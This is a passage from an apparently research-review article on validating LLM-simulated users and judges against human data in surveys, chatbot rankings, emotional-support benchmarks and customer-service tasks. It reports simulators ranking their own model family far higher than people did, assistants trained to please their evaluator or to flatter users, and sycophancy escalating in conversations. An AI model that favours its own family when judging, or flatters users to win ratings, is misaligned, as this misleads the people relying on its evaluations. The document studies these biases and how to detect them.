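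Comparing several models identifies invalid contrasts better than running one model repeatedly. For five of the six simulators, variation between a simulator's own runs predicted its invalid contrasts barely better than chance (AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58), while disagreement with the other simulators predicted them with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. Using one model from each of the four families worked as well as using all six.

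### Why more model families help so little

Drawing simulators from more companies reduces their shared error only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

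$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

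Zerhoudi's survey simulators seem no more independent. A shared component of 58% among six simulators implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the errors of any two, which makes the six worth about 1.7 independent simulators by Kohli's formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts on 568 questions and found higher error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so a crowd of models lacks some of the independence that makes a crowd of people accurate.

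A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing simulators from different families reduces the correlation without necessarily reducing the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the reason. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

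$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and a lower correlation does not reduce it. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and with 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the second model comes from another family but accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate rises to 9.5%, even with the correlation at 0.26.

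Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, within and across model families, among 15 models with public weights. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing across families reduced joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An evaluator choosing a second simulator should therefore care at least as much about how accurately it matches human data as about who made it.

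The same researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. A survey researcher could also ask simulators a question in opposite wordings. But this would miss simulators that are consistently wrong, because their answers don't contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues found that when models are trained to answer such pairs consistently, almost all their errors are of this consistent kind.

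### Correcting with human answers from other countries

A shared error that is constant across countries can be estimated in some countries and removed in others. Zerhoudi divided the 12 countries into seven for calibration and five for testing. For each answer option, the correction was the average gap between the simulated and human shares in the seven calibration countries. Subtracting it from the simulated shares in the other five reduced their mean error from 19.4 points to 12.9. As a placebo, Zerhoudi shuffled the corrections among questions, which raised the error to 24.6 points. So the benefit came from information about each question, not from a general effect such as pulling extreme estimates towards the middle.

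The correction also worked best on questions with the most constant error, as the decomposition implied. It reduced the mean error by 12.3 points in the third of questions with the most constant error and by 1.9 points in the third with the least. The AUC for levels hardly changed, and disagreement between simulators did not change at all, because the correction moved all six estimates by the same amount.

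The corrected levels were more accurate than the contrasts, with 12.9 points of error against 16.6. The two figures cover different sets of countries, but the result makes sense. Correction and subtraction both remove the constant part of the error, but a corrected level then contains one country's leftover error, while a contrast contains two countries'. Correcting the two levels before subtracting them doesn't change the contrast, because the same correction applies to both and cancels out. A researcher may therefore get more from estimating the shared error than from subtraction, but only if people in several other populations have already answered the same question.

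### Referring disputed estimates to people

Where there is no such human data, disagreement can at least help researchers decide where to collect some. Zerhoudi ranked the contrasts by disagreement and simulated referring the most disputed 20% to human respondents, keeping the simulated answers for the rest. Among contrasts with a verdict, the invalid share fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. These two percentages weight each question equally, whereas the table weights each contrast equally. The table's last row is approximate and was calculated by subtraction from the first two.

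| Contrasts | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| Least disputed 80%, kept | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| Most disputed 20%, referred | about 2% | about 62% | about 36% |

High disagreement is strong evidence against a contrast, since the human data supported hardly any of the referred ones. Low disagreement is only weak evidence in favour, since a fifth of the remaining contrasts were contradicted even after half had been referred. The rule is still clearly better than choosing at random how to spend a budget for human testing. The most disputed 20% of contrasts contained more than a third of all the contradicted ones, while a random 20% would contain a fifth.

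How many contrasts to refer to a human study depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong estimate costs $c_{\text{wrong}}$, and a human study costs $c_{\text{human}}$ and gives the correct answer, referral is worthwhile whenever the probability that the estimate is invalid exceeds $c_{\text{human}}/c_{\text{wrong}}$. Zerhoudi estimated those probabilities from disagreement, again learning the relation in seven countries and testing it in five, this time on questions with ordered answers. When a human study cost 30% as much as an error, the rule kept only 35% of the simulated contrasts and reduced total costs by 13%. The largest saving at any ratio was 17%. These savings are modest for a method whose main attraction is its low cost, and they are based on assumed costs rather than a real research budget.

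All these tests used existing survey answers, some of which may have been in the models' training data. Zerhoudi proposes a stricter test, in which researchers finalize the simulated predictions and the analysis plan before collecting any human responses.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

The evidence is less favourable to contrasts between groups within a population. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, then compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Two of the models were from Anthropic's Claude series and two from Meta's Llama series. Group membership predicted the simulated answers far more strongly than it predicted the real ones. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence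 in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers.

Chen and colleagues then measured how this would affect comparisons between simulated groups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values questions. If a simulator multiplies every gap by 2.3, a true difference of ten points becomes 23, and the 13-point error exceeds Zerhoudi's margin. The model also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the World Values comparisons, which multiplication alone would not cause. In 28% of the World Values comparisons, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was ten or less. That figure reached 41% for two of the other models.

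Some of this inflation is probably statistical noise. The human figures come from the full surveys, but each model answered for only about 100 people per question, and chance tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. Picking the most extreme group is also a hard test when several are nearly level. But noise can't explain the largest discrepancies. On whether government or individuals should take responsibility for people's welfare, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than five points and simulated ones by 74.

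Estimates for a whole population held up better. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, the overall distribution on the American questions was close to the human one. An overall estimate can be right while the differences between groups are wrong, if the errors have opposite signs in different groups. Suppose two groups of equal size both support a policy at 50%, and a simulator puts one at 70% and the other at 30%. The overall estimate of 50% is correct, but the 40-point gap between the groups is false. Stereotyping therefore does the most damage to comparisons between groups, where shared biases were supposed to cancel out.

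Larger models were no better, and Sonnet exaggerated the influence of group membership more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The models also added no information about individuals. On the American questions, the best model only matched a table listing the most common human answer for each demographic profile, and on the World Values questions all four did much worse than the table. Anyone with enough human data to build such a table can use it as a simple baseline, which a simulator should beat before it replaces human respondents.

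Other researchers have found similar errors. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Smith's accompanying overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), adds that errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), researchers had models generate people's social networks and compared the networks' partisan mix with what survey respondents reported. Every model put too few Democrats in the networks of Hispanic respondents and people with a degree, and larger models did the same. Because the models share these errors, comparing models does not reveal them.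 Subtracting one group's results from another's does not remove the errors either, because they differ between groups.

The direction of the error varies. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) asked models how opinion is distributed within a group, and the models overstated the disagreement within ideological groups, especially among liberals. The prompting method may explain part of the difference, though Chen and colleagues also tried asking for distributions and still found exaggerated group effects. Until researchers can predict the error's direction, shrinking every simulated gap is as likely to harm some comparisons as to help others.

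### From populations to AI systems

The finding that 65% of the shared error was constant across countries does not show how much is constant across AI assistants. Zerhoudi's simulators answered the same question each time and only the population changed, whereas an evaluator comparing two assistants keeps the population the same and has the simulated user respond to different text. Zerhoudi makes the same point, and cites earlier work on conversational search in which a simulated user overstated a system's effectiveness on the turns where real users found little, an error that favours the weaker system.

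A similar pattern appears when models act as judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others on multiple-choice questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. This shrinks the measured gap between a weak system and a strong one, and the inflation was sometimes greatest for models from the judge's own company. These were exam questions, not conversations, but the result is a reason to expect a simulator's bias to depend on the system under test.

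## Ranking AI systems with real and simulated users

To test whether simulated users rank AI systems correctly, researchers need real and simulated users to try the same systems. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such an experiment with 530 people from 52 countries, then again with a simulated copy of each person.

The participants had all taken part two years earlier in PRISM, a study in which 1,500 people described themselves and rated chatbot replies. Kirk and colleagues compared four systems, some of which they had built from those ratings:

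- The base system was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as released.
- The pooled system was the same model after further training on the ratings of all PRISM participants together.
- The personalised system had similar training, plus ten learned tokens per participant that encode that person's tastes.
- The prompted system was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions, based either on demographics alone or also on a summary of the earlier ratings.

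Each person completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, personal values, something controversial and emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from all four unnamed systems side by side, talked to all of them for at least two minutes and then ranked them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics and their own written statements about their values and how an AI should behave. In the "judgement" condition, it read the four transcripts from a real person's round and ranked them. In the "dynamic" condition, it received the same instruction as the person, held its own conversations with the four systems and then ranked those. The dynamic condition is closer to ordinary practice because evaluators usually have no human transcripts to show the simulator.

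### A good overall order and poor individual predictions

People liked the personalised system best. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated it 5.8 points above the base system, compared with 4.3 points above for the pooled system and 3.6 points below for the prompted one. To compare people with simulators, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which combines many rankings into one strength per system. A system's share of the total strength is its chance of coming first. Across 1,855 matched rounds, the strengths from simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.99 in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic condition.

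These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only four systems. People clearly preferred two of the systems to the other two, so any simulator that separates the two pairs will score highly. The judgement condition had the higher correlation but wrongly ranked the pooled system above the personalised one, while the dynamic condition ranked all four correctly. This mistake is small, because people's ratings of those two systems differed by only 1.5 points, and the difference in how often each came first was not statistically significant.

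Agreement with individuals was much worse. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings by counting the pairs they order the same way, $C$, and the pairs they order oppositely, $D$. Four systems make six pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.22 in the judgement condition and 0.11 in the dynamic condition, so the simulator ordered about 61% and 56% of pairs as the person had, against 50% by chance. People are not perfectly consistent either. When Kirk and colleagues converted each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly, $\tau$ was 0.57, which is a realistic ceiling.

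Predicting the same ranking for everyone, in order of the systems' overall popularity, would have done about as well as the better simulation. The odds of people ranking the personalised, pooled and prompted systems first were about 1.7, 1.6 and 0.8 times those for the base system. Under the Plackett–Luce model, those odds imply that the fixed ranking would achieve a $\tau$ of about 0.22 and name the person's favourite about 33% of the time. The judgement condition named the favourite 40% of the time, and the dynamic condition 32%.

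Simulated users that predict individual people poorly can still produce a correct overall ranking of AI systems, but they can't support conclusions about which system suits which user. That is the main question in research on personalised AI, where published tests usually rely on simulated users, as Kirk and colleagues point out.

### Position, conversation style and feedback

The simulated users' choices depended heavily on the order in which they read the conversations. In the dynamic condition, they picked the system they read first as the best in 44.9% of rounds and the one they read last in 7.2%. Both figures would be 25% if order had no effect. In the judgement condition, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People showed only a mild preference for the last position, picking it in 28.6% of rounds.

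Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the systems in every round, so each system benefited equally often. This mostly cancelled the bias, but it added noise and narrowed the gaps between systems. A fixed order would have strongly favoured some systems over others, and the results would mostly have reflected that order. First place had a six-to-one advantage over last place, while the most popular system had only about a two-to-one advantage over the least popular.

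Randomisation cannot correct for differences that arise within the conversation. GPT-5.4 scored both sides' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). On average across the four systems, replies to simulated users were more sycophantic than replies to people by 0.41 points, more specific by 0.85 and more opinionated by 1.25. If simulated users change one system's behaviour more than another's, the comparison is biased.

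Part of the reason is that the simulated users behaved differently from people. They averaged 3.41 for sycophancy towards the assistant, whereas people averaged 1.18, with nine in ten getting the minimum score. They volunteered more about themselves, often repeating their profile word for word, and wrote long, polished messages, while people's were short and untidy. They also chose safer topics, such as universal basic income or remote work, while people brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. The difference in variety was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most and the simulated ones were much alike. If two assistants differ mainly in how they handle unusual distress, a simulation like this one may never produce the messages that would reveal the difference.

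The two sides also influenced each other differently. Kirk and colleagues predicted each side's score at one turn from both sides' scores at the previous turn. The table gives the predicted change in one side's score for each one-point increase in the other's previous score.

| Trait and direction of influence | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, system to user | +0.057 | +0.057 |
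| Sycophancy, user to system | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, system to user | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Relationship-seeking, user to system | +0.139 | −0.084 |

Relationship-seeking means treating the other side as a friend. When people talked with the systems, sycophancy and relationship-seeking escalated, because each side responded to these traits in the other by showing more of them. With simulated users, the systems responded by showing less. The simulated users were already more sycophantic than the systems by their second message, so the systems may have been reacting to a degree of flattery that people rarely show. This reversal matters most for long conversations. Suppose assistant A matches a user's flattery and assistant B does not. With people, the difference between them would grow each turn, but a simulation in which A also becomes less flattering could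 show no difference.

### Faults that people reward too

People and simulated users both preferred more sycophantic systems. Each additional point of sycophancy raised a system's odds of ranking first by about 18%, with no detectable difference between the two groups. Both also preferred longer replies, with the odds rising by about 15% per 100 characters. The groups differed on relationship-seeking, which people rewarded but simulated users in the dynamic condition did not.

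Training on human ratings had made the systems more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, with the two fine-tuned systems scoring 0.50 and 0.63 points higher on these traits than the other two. Their lead in the human ranking therefore comes partly from flattery, and the simulators reproduced that lead partly because they also favor flattering responses. This agreement is a success if an evaluator wants to know which system people prefer, but it doesn't establish which system is better aligned. People and simulators can both be wrong in the same direction, and correlating their rankings would not reveal the error.

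A human study meant to check an alignment ranking therefore has to measure the outcome in question. For sycophancy, that could be whether people who start with a false belief still hold it after the conversation, which a preference score does not measure. Even measures of preference were inconsistent in this experiment. People would pay most for the system they rated highest in 72% of cases, but their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which system they wrote to first, in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

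### Simulators that favour their own family

All four systems in PRISM-X were Llama models and the simulator was GPT-4o, so the experiment could not show whether a simulator favours models from its own family. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing 15 models on 213 scenarios in which the assistant has to manage someone's emotions, for example by comforting a grieving user or by staying firm but friendly under pressure. The simulator plays the user and, after each reply, updates its ratings of how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage. The final score runs from −100, for a clear breakdown, to +100, for a realistic good outcome.

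Zhu and colleagues ran every test with two simulators, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were also among the 15 systems being tested. People then talked to pairs of unnamed models in the same scenarios and chose the better one, producing more than 4,000 comparisons.

| System under test | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
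| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Each simulator ranked its own model far higher than people did. People saw almost no difference between Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, Qwen3-Max led by 6.2 points, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user, Qwen3-Max trailed by 8.5. That 14.7-point swing is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on either list.

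With each simulator's own model left out, the two simulators' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlations with people's rankings were 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leaving out those models is reasonable for judging how well a simulator ranks other models, but the resulting figures are too favorable for an evaluator who must also rank models related to the simulator. With all 15 models included, the published ranks give correlations of 0.77 and 0.61 with people, and only 0.70 between the simulators. Two small Qwen models that came last on every list also raise the correlations with people. Without them and each simulator's own model, those correlations fall to about 0.71 and 0.52.

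The rankings of the two Gemini models illustrate a bias that the simulators share. People ranked these models first and second, but both simulators ranked them lower. One put Gemini-3-Flash six places lower and the other eight. Based on a sample of conversations, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people liked how Gemini spoke as if it were on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". This seems to have affected the simulators' rankings less.

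Two models can be related even when their names do not show it. A developer may train an assistant on another company's model output without disclosing it, and this can also cause preference leakage, the bias described earlier towards models trained on output from the judge or a related model.

An evaluator can have people compare conversations with systems related and unrelated to the simulator, without telling them which is which, and calculate the simulator's error separately for each group. If the error is the same in both, the family relationship has not distorted the comparison. Human judgments are needed because the disagreement between two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, proves that at least one is biased, but not which one or by how much. Averaging their scores happens to give nearly the right answer here, a gap of about one point, because the two biases are similar in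 size and opposite in direction. Averaging does not correct the scores of the Gemini models, which both simulators underrated. An evaluator can also add a known favouritism to the data to test whether a check is sensitive enough to detect it, as a later section discusses.

### When the order depends on who plays the user

Different simulators can rank AI systems differently even when none of the systems is related to a simulator. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, starting from the small open model Qwen3-8B. They tested several versions of the assistant on eight tasks with nine other simulated users. In one task, the assistant tries to persuade the user, and a higher score means more success. The table compares the original model with two trained versions, the second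 of which received extra coaching based on how the simulated user reacted to each reply.

| Who plays the user | Before training | After training | After training with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 54.8 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 32.9 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

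According to a footnote to the results, Claude-Opus-5 refused to play the user in this task, and the software recorded each refusal as a score of zero, so the zeros are not evidence that it resists persuasion. An evaluator would notice refusals like these because they leave every assistant tied. A simulator that refused more often with one assistant than with another would be more dangerous, because the refusals would look like a real difference between the assistants, so evaluators should count refusals separately. Without Claude-Opus-5, the scores for all the assistants tested still range from 8.7 to 68.7.

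That range matters for ranking because the assistants' order changed with the simulated user. With GPT-5.6 as the user, training made the assistant more persuasive and coaching made it even more persuasive, but with Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, each step made it less persuasive. The coached assistant beat the original with five of the eight simulated users in the persuasion task and lost with the other three. No people took part in the task, so the results do not show which order is right.

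This disagreement doesn't show in the average over all eight tasks, where the coached assistant beat both the original and the version without coaching under all nine simulated users. Phan and colleagues' evidence for a general improvement is therefore fairly consistent across simulators, but it is not evidence about persuasion, the task of most concern in a test for manipulation.

### Simulated users who become different people

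Even a single simulator may represent different populations when it talks to different systems. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health-coaching assistants that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One assistant discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. The language model playing the man fills in details missing from its instructions to fit the conversation, so it may play a serious athlete with the technical assistant and a less active man with the other. Although both simulated users started from the same description, a difference in their satisfaction may come from these differences between them rather than from the assistants.

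In the notation of Lin and colleagues, $A$ is the assistant, $Y$ the outcome, $L$ the attributes in the description and $X$ the full set of the user's attributes, most of them unstated. A simulated experiment estimates

$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\; P(X=x \mid A=a, L).$$

In a randomised trial with people, the last term would be $P(X=x \mid L)$, because the assistant cannot change who the participants were before they used it. In the simulation, this term depends on $a$, so the comparison mixes the effect of the assistant with a difference between two populations, as selection bias does in observational studies.

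To see how large the effect can be, suppose half of all real users are athletes, and either assistant satisfies 50% of athletes and 80% of other people. Both assistants would then satisfy 65% of real users. If the technical assistant turns the simulated user into an athlete in 80% of runs and the other assistant does so in 20%, simulated satisfaction would be 56% for the technical assistant and 74% for the other, an 18-point gap that does not exist among real users. Giving both assistants the same persona descriptions, the usual way to keep a comparison fair, does not prevent this error.

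Lin and colleagues detect drift with negative controls, which are questions about traits the assistant could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. If the simulated users' answers differ between assistants, the users have drifted. They measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions of answers. In the example above, the distance for athletic status is 0.6. With few runs, the distance will be above zero by chance even if the users have not drifted.

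The tests covered simulators from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Gemini families in three settings. In the first, the simulated user read a leading statement before answering a survey question. In the other two, the user asked an assistant for a book or a film, and the assistant had instructions to praise or criticize a particular title. Most simulators played 100 personas, with 30 runs each. For many simulators, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions. In the film setting, two of the smaller and older models showed very little drift, which fits the explanation that drift comes from a model's ability to infer unstated context.

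Adding detail to the descriptions often reduced the drift, but the kind of detail mattered. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users for further attributes, kept the answers the same in both conditions and reran the experiment. In the survey setting, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, and adding attributes related to the experiment's topic then reduced it. The estimated treatment effect changed over the first few rounds before settling. In the health example, stating whether each simulated user is an athlete would remove the false gap, but stating their income might not.

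Lin and colleagues compared simulated conditions only with each other, so a settled estimate can still differ from the human effect. Researchers can check this with a randomised trial in which people use at least one pair of the systems. They ask participants about their background before the conversation, so that the system cannot influence the answers, and repeat the control questions afterwards. If only the simulated users' answers shift, the drift is an artefact. If people's answers shift too, the question is a poor control. This could be true of stated political ideology, which a leading statement might change slightly in real people. The trial also shows whether adding detail brought the simulated effect closer to the human one, which the control questions alone cannot establish.

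### Systems tuned on their own examiner

Simulator bias can also start to affect systems unequally when developers optimise one of them against the simulator. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes how this happens with search engines that use language models. Researchers first validate a judge by showing that it ranks existing systems as people do. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. This often produces a real improvement, which people confirm. But the judge is now grading systems that contain something very similar to itself, and it was validated only on systems that did not.

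Her analogy uses BM25, a classic keyword search method. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. The companion article, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, explains why a panel of judges or a judge from another model family is only a temporary defence. Developers can train against a panel as easily as against one judge, and models from different families still share much of their training text.

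In EIBench, Zhu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 2,009 further scenarios with Qwen3-Max simulating the user, then tested the models with both simulators.

| Model | Qwen3-Max as user, before | After | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 | +22.4 | −23.7 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 | +28.7 | +5.8 | +18.9 |

The smaller model kept most of its gain when the simulator changed, but the larger model lost almost half. The larger model scored above all 15 systems in the original comparison with the simulator it had trained on, but would have ranked below seven of them with the other simulator. The gains were smaller with the second simulator mainly in scenarios that depend on warmth and comfort, where Zhu and colleagues think the two simulators may have different preferences. The trained models also improved on two outside benchmarks,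 so their gains are unlikely to be purely an artefact of the training simulator. However, language models also scored those benchmarks, and the human comparisons covered only the original 15 systems, not the trained models.

Dietz recommends checking the current systems with fresh human judgements in every round of evaluation. People would use new scenarios to compare a tuned assistant with its version from before tuning, and would also compare it with its closest rivals. If the assistant's gain is larger with simulated users than with people, the excess comes from fitting the assistant to the simulator.

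Dietz argues that human judgement is a safer reference because developers cannot build it into a system as a reusable component in the same way. PRISM-X suggests a limit. Two of its systems were trained on human ratings, some from the same people who later judged the systems, and the training increased the flattery that people reward. Using new participants prevents a system from exploiting the quirks of particular raters, but the system can still exploit weaknesses that most people share.

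### Where to spend the human comparisons

Human comparisons are expensive, and most are wasted on pairs of systems that any simulator would order correctly. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, show how much a simulator's accuracy depends on how far apart the systems are in quality. They had a language model stand in for a user and rate the results of 12 search systems, then compared its ranking with one based on relevance judgements from assessors at NIST, the US standards agency. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.66 on test questions from 2023 and 0.91 on those from both 2024 and 2025.

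Among the six systems closest to each other in quality, $\tau$ was 0.33 in 2023, not significantly better than chance, and 0.87 in 2024. Six systems make 15 pairs, so the method ordered 10 pairs correctly in 2023 and 14 in 2024. A good overall correlation therefore does not guarantee that the method will rank similar systems correctly.

Simulating a person also contributes little to the rankings. When Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the user's description, the agreement was as good as before, so it appears to come from the language model's ability to recognise relevant text. Relevance is fairly objective, and a simulator is likely to do worse when the outcome is whether a user feels persuaded or comforted.

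Having the simulator write the queries also produced the bias in favour of weak systems mentioned earlier. On the 2024 questions, where real users' queries found very little, an ordinary prompted simulator overstated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the simulator to write short queries reduced this bias to 0.087, and training it on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which was not statistically significant. On an easier set of questions from 2023, the ordinary simulator's bias was only 0.009, which was also not significant.

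The published EIBench scores show what might be gained by having people compare only models with close simulated scores. With Qwen3-Max as the simulator, people ordered 22 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models differently, and the simulated scores in all 22 were less than six points apart. Only 55 pairs were that close, so people could have skipped the other 50 without missing any of these disagreements. Spreading the same 4,000 comparisons over the 55 close pairs would have given about 73 per pair instead of 38.

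With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, a six-point limit would have missed six of the 27 pairs on which people disagreed with it, because those six were more than six points apart. Three of them involved DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself, including the widest, an 8.5-point lead over Qwen3-Max. Some of the disagreements are probably noise in the human data. If each model took part in about 530 comparisons, its human score has a standard error of roughly 15 Elo points, and six of the models were within 30 points of each other.

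An evaluator therefore has to use human data to decide what gap in simulated scores is too small to trust. Only a differential bias larger than the true gap can reverse the order of two systems, so this limit should reflect the differential biases seen in earlier human comparisons. The margin of error on the simulated scores can't set the limit because it leaves out the bias. Systems related to the simulator or tuned on it need human comparisons however far ahead they are. A random sample of the pairs with gaps above the limit also needs them, in case the limit is too low.

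Some pairs are too close even for people. If a share $0.5 + \delta$ of users prefer one system, the number of independent comparisons needed to detect the preference, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 800. The preference between the two best systems in PRISM-X, which one simulation ranked in the wrong order, was roughly 51.5%, and detecting it would take nearly 9,000. For pairs this close, the evaluator can decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie, and report a tie when the human data rule out anything larger.

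## Absolute rates of task success, reliance and persuasion against human data

Customer service is convenient for testing whether simulated users give the right absolute success rates, because software can check the outcome. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent with access to a company's database handles a customer's request under the company's rules. The agent succeeds if its replies contain the required information and the database ends in the expected state. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer.

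On the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulator moved the measured success rate by as much as 8.9 points.

To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They based difficulty on how often GPT-4o, playing both sides, had completed the task in five earlier runs (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time when people in the United States played the customer and 50.0% of the time with simulated customers, so the simulation overestimated success by 4.8 percentage points. These rates are not comparable with the 67% to 76% above, because the 18 tasks are harder on average than the full set.

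The small overall error hides much larger ones. Seshadri and colleagues also calculated an expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|,$$

where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human attempts. It came to 15.1 points, three times the error in the average, because errors in opposite directions offset each other in an average but not in this sum. On the tasks that simulated customers never completed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On the tasks that simulated customers completed 60% of the time, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

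A constant correction can't remove errors that change direction. Subtracting 4.8 points would give the right average for these 18 tasks, but a set of the hardest tasks would need about 31 points added, and a set from the 60% level would need 21 subtracted. Stretching or compressing the scale may not work either. If the six levels have roughly equal weight, the published averages imply that the simulation overstated or nearly matched people's success at every level except the hardest. People would then have completed the "hardest" tasks more often than those one level easier.

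Part of this reversal is probably chance. A task that simulated customers complete 20% of the time will fail in all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group would have succeeded occasionally with more simulated runs. Chance does not explain the 60% group. The average for all retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks picked for scoring 60% in five runs should do slightly better, if anything, when repeated, but they did far worse with people.

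The error also differs between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers.

Even when a simulation matches the human success rate, its failures can have different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones. The human failures more often came from the customer misunderstanding or only partly following the task. A developer working from the simulated failures would focus too much on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused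 customers.

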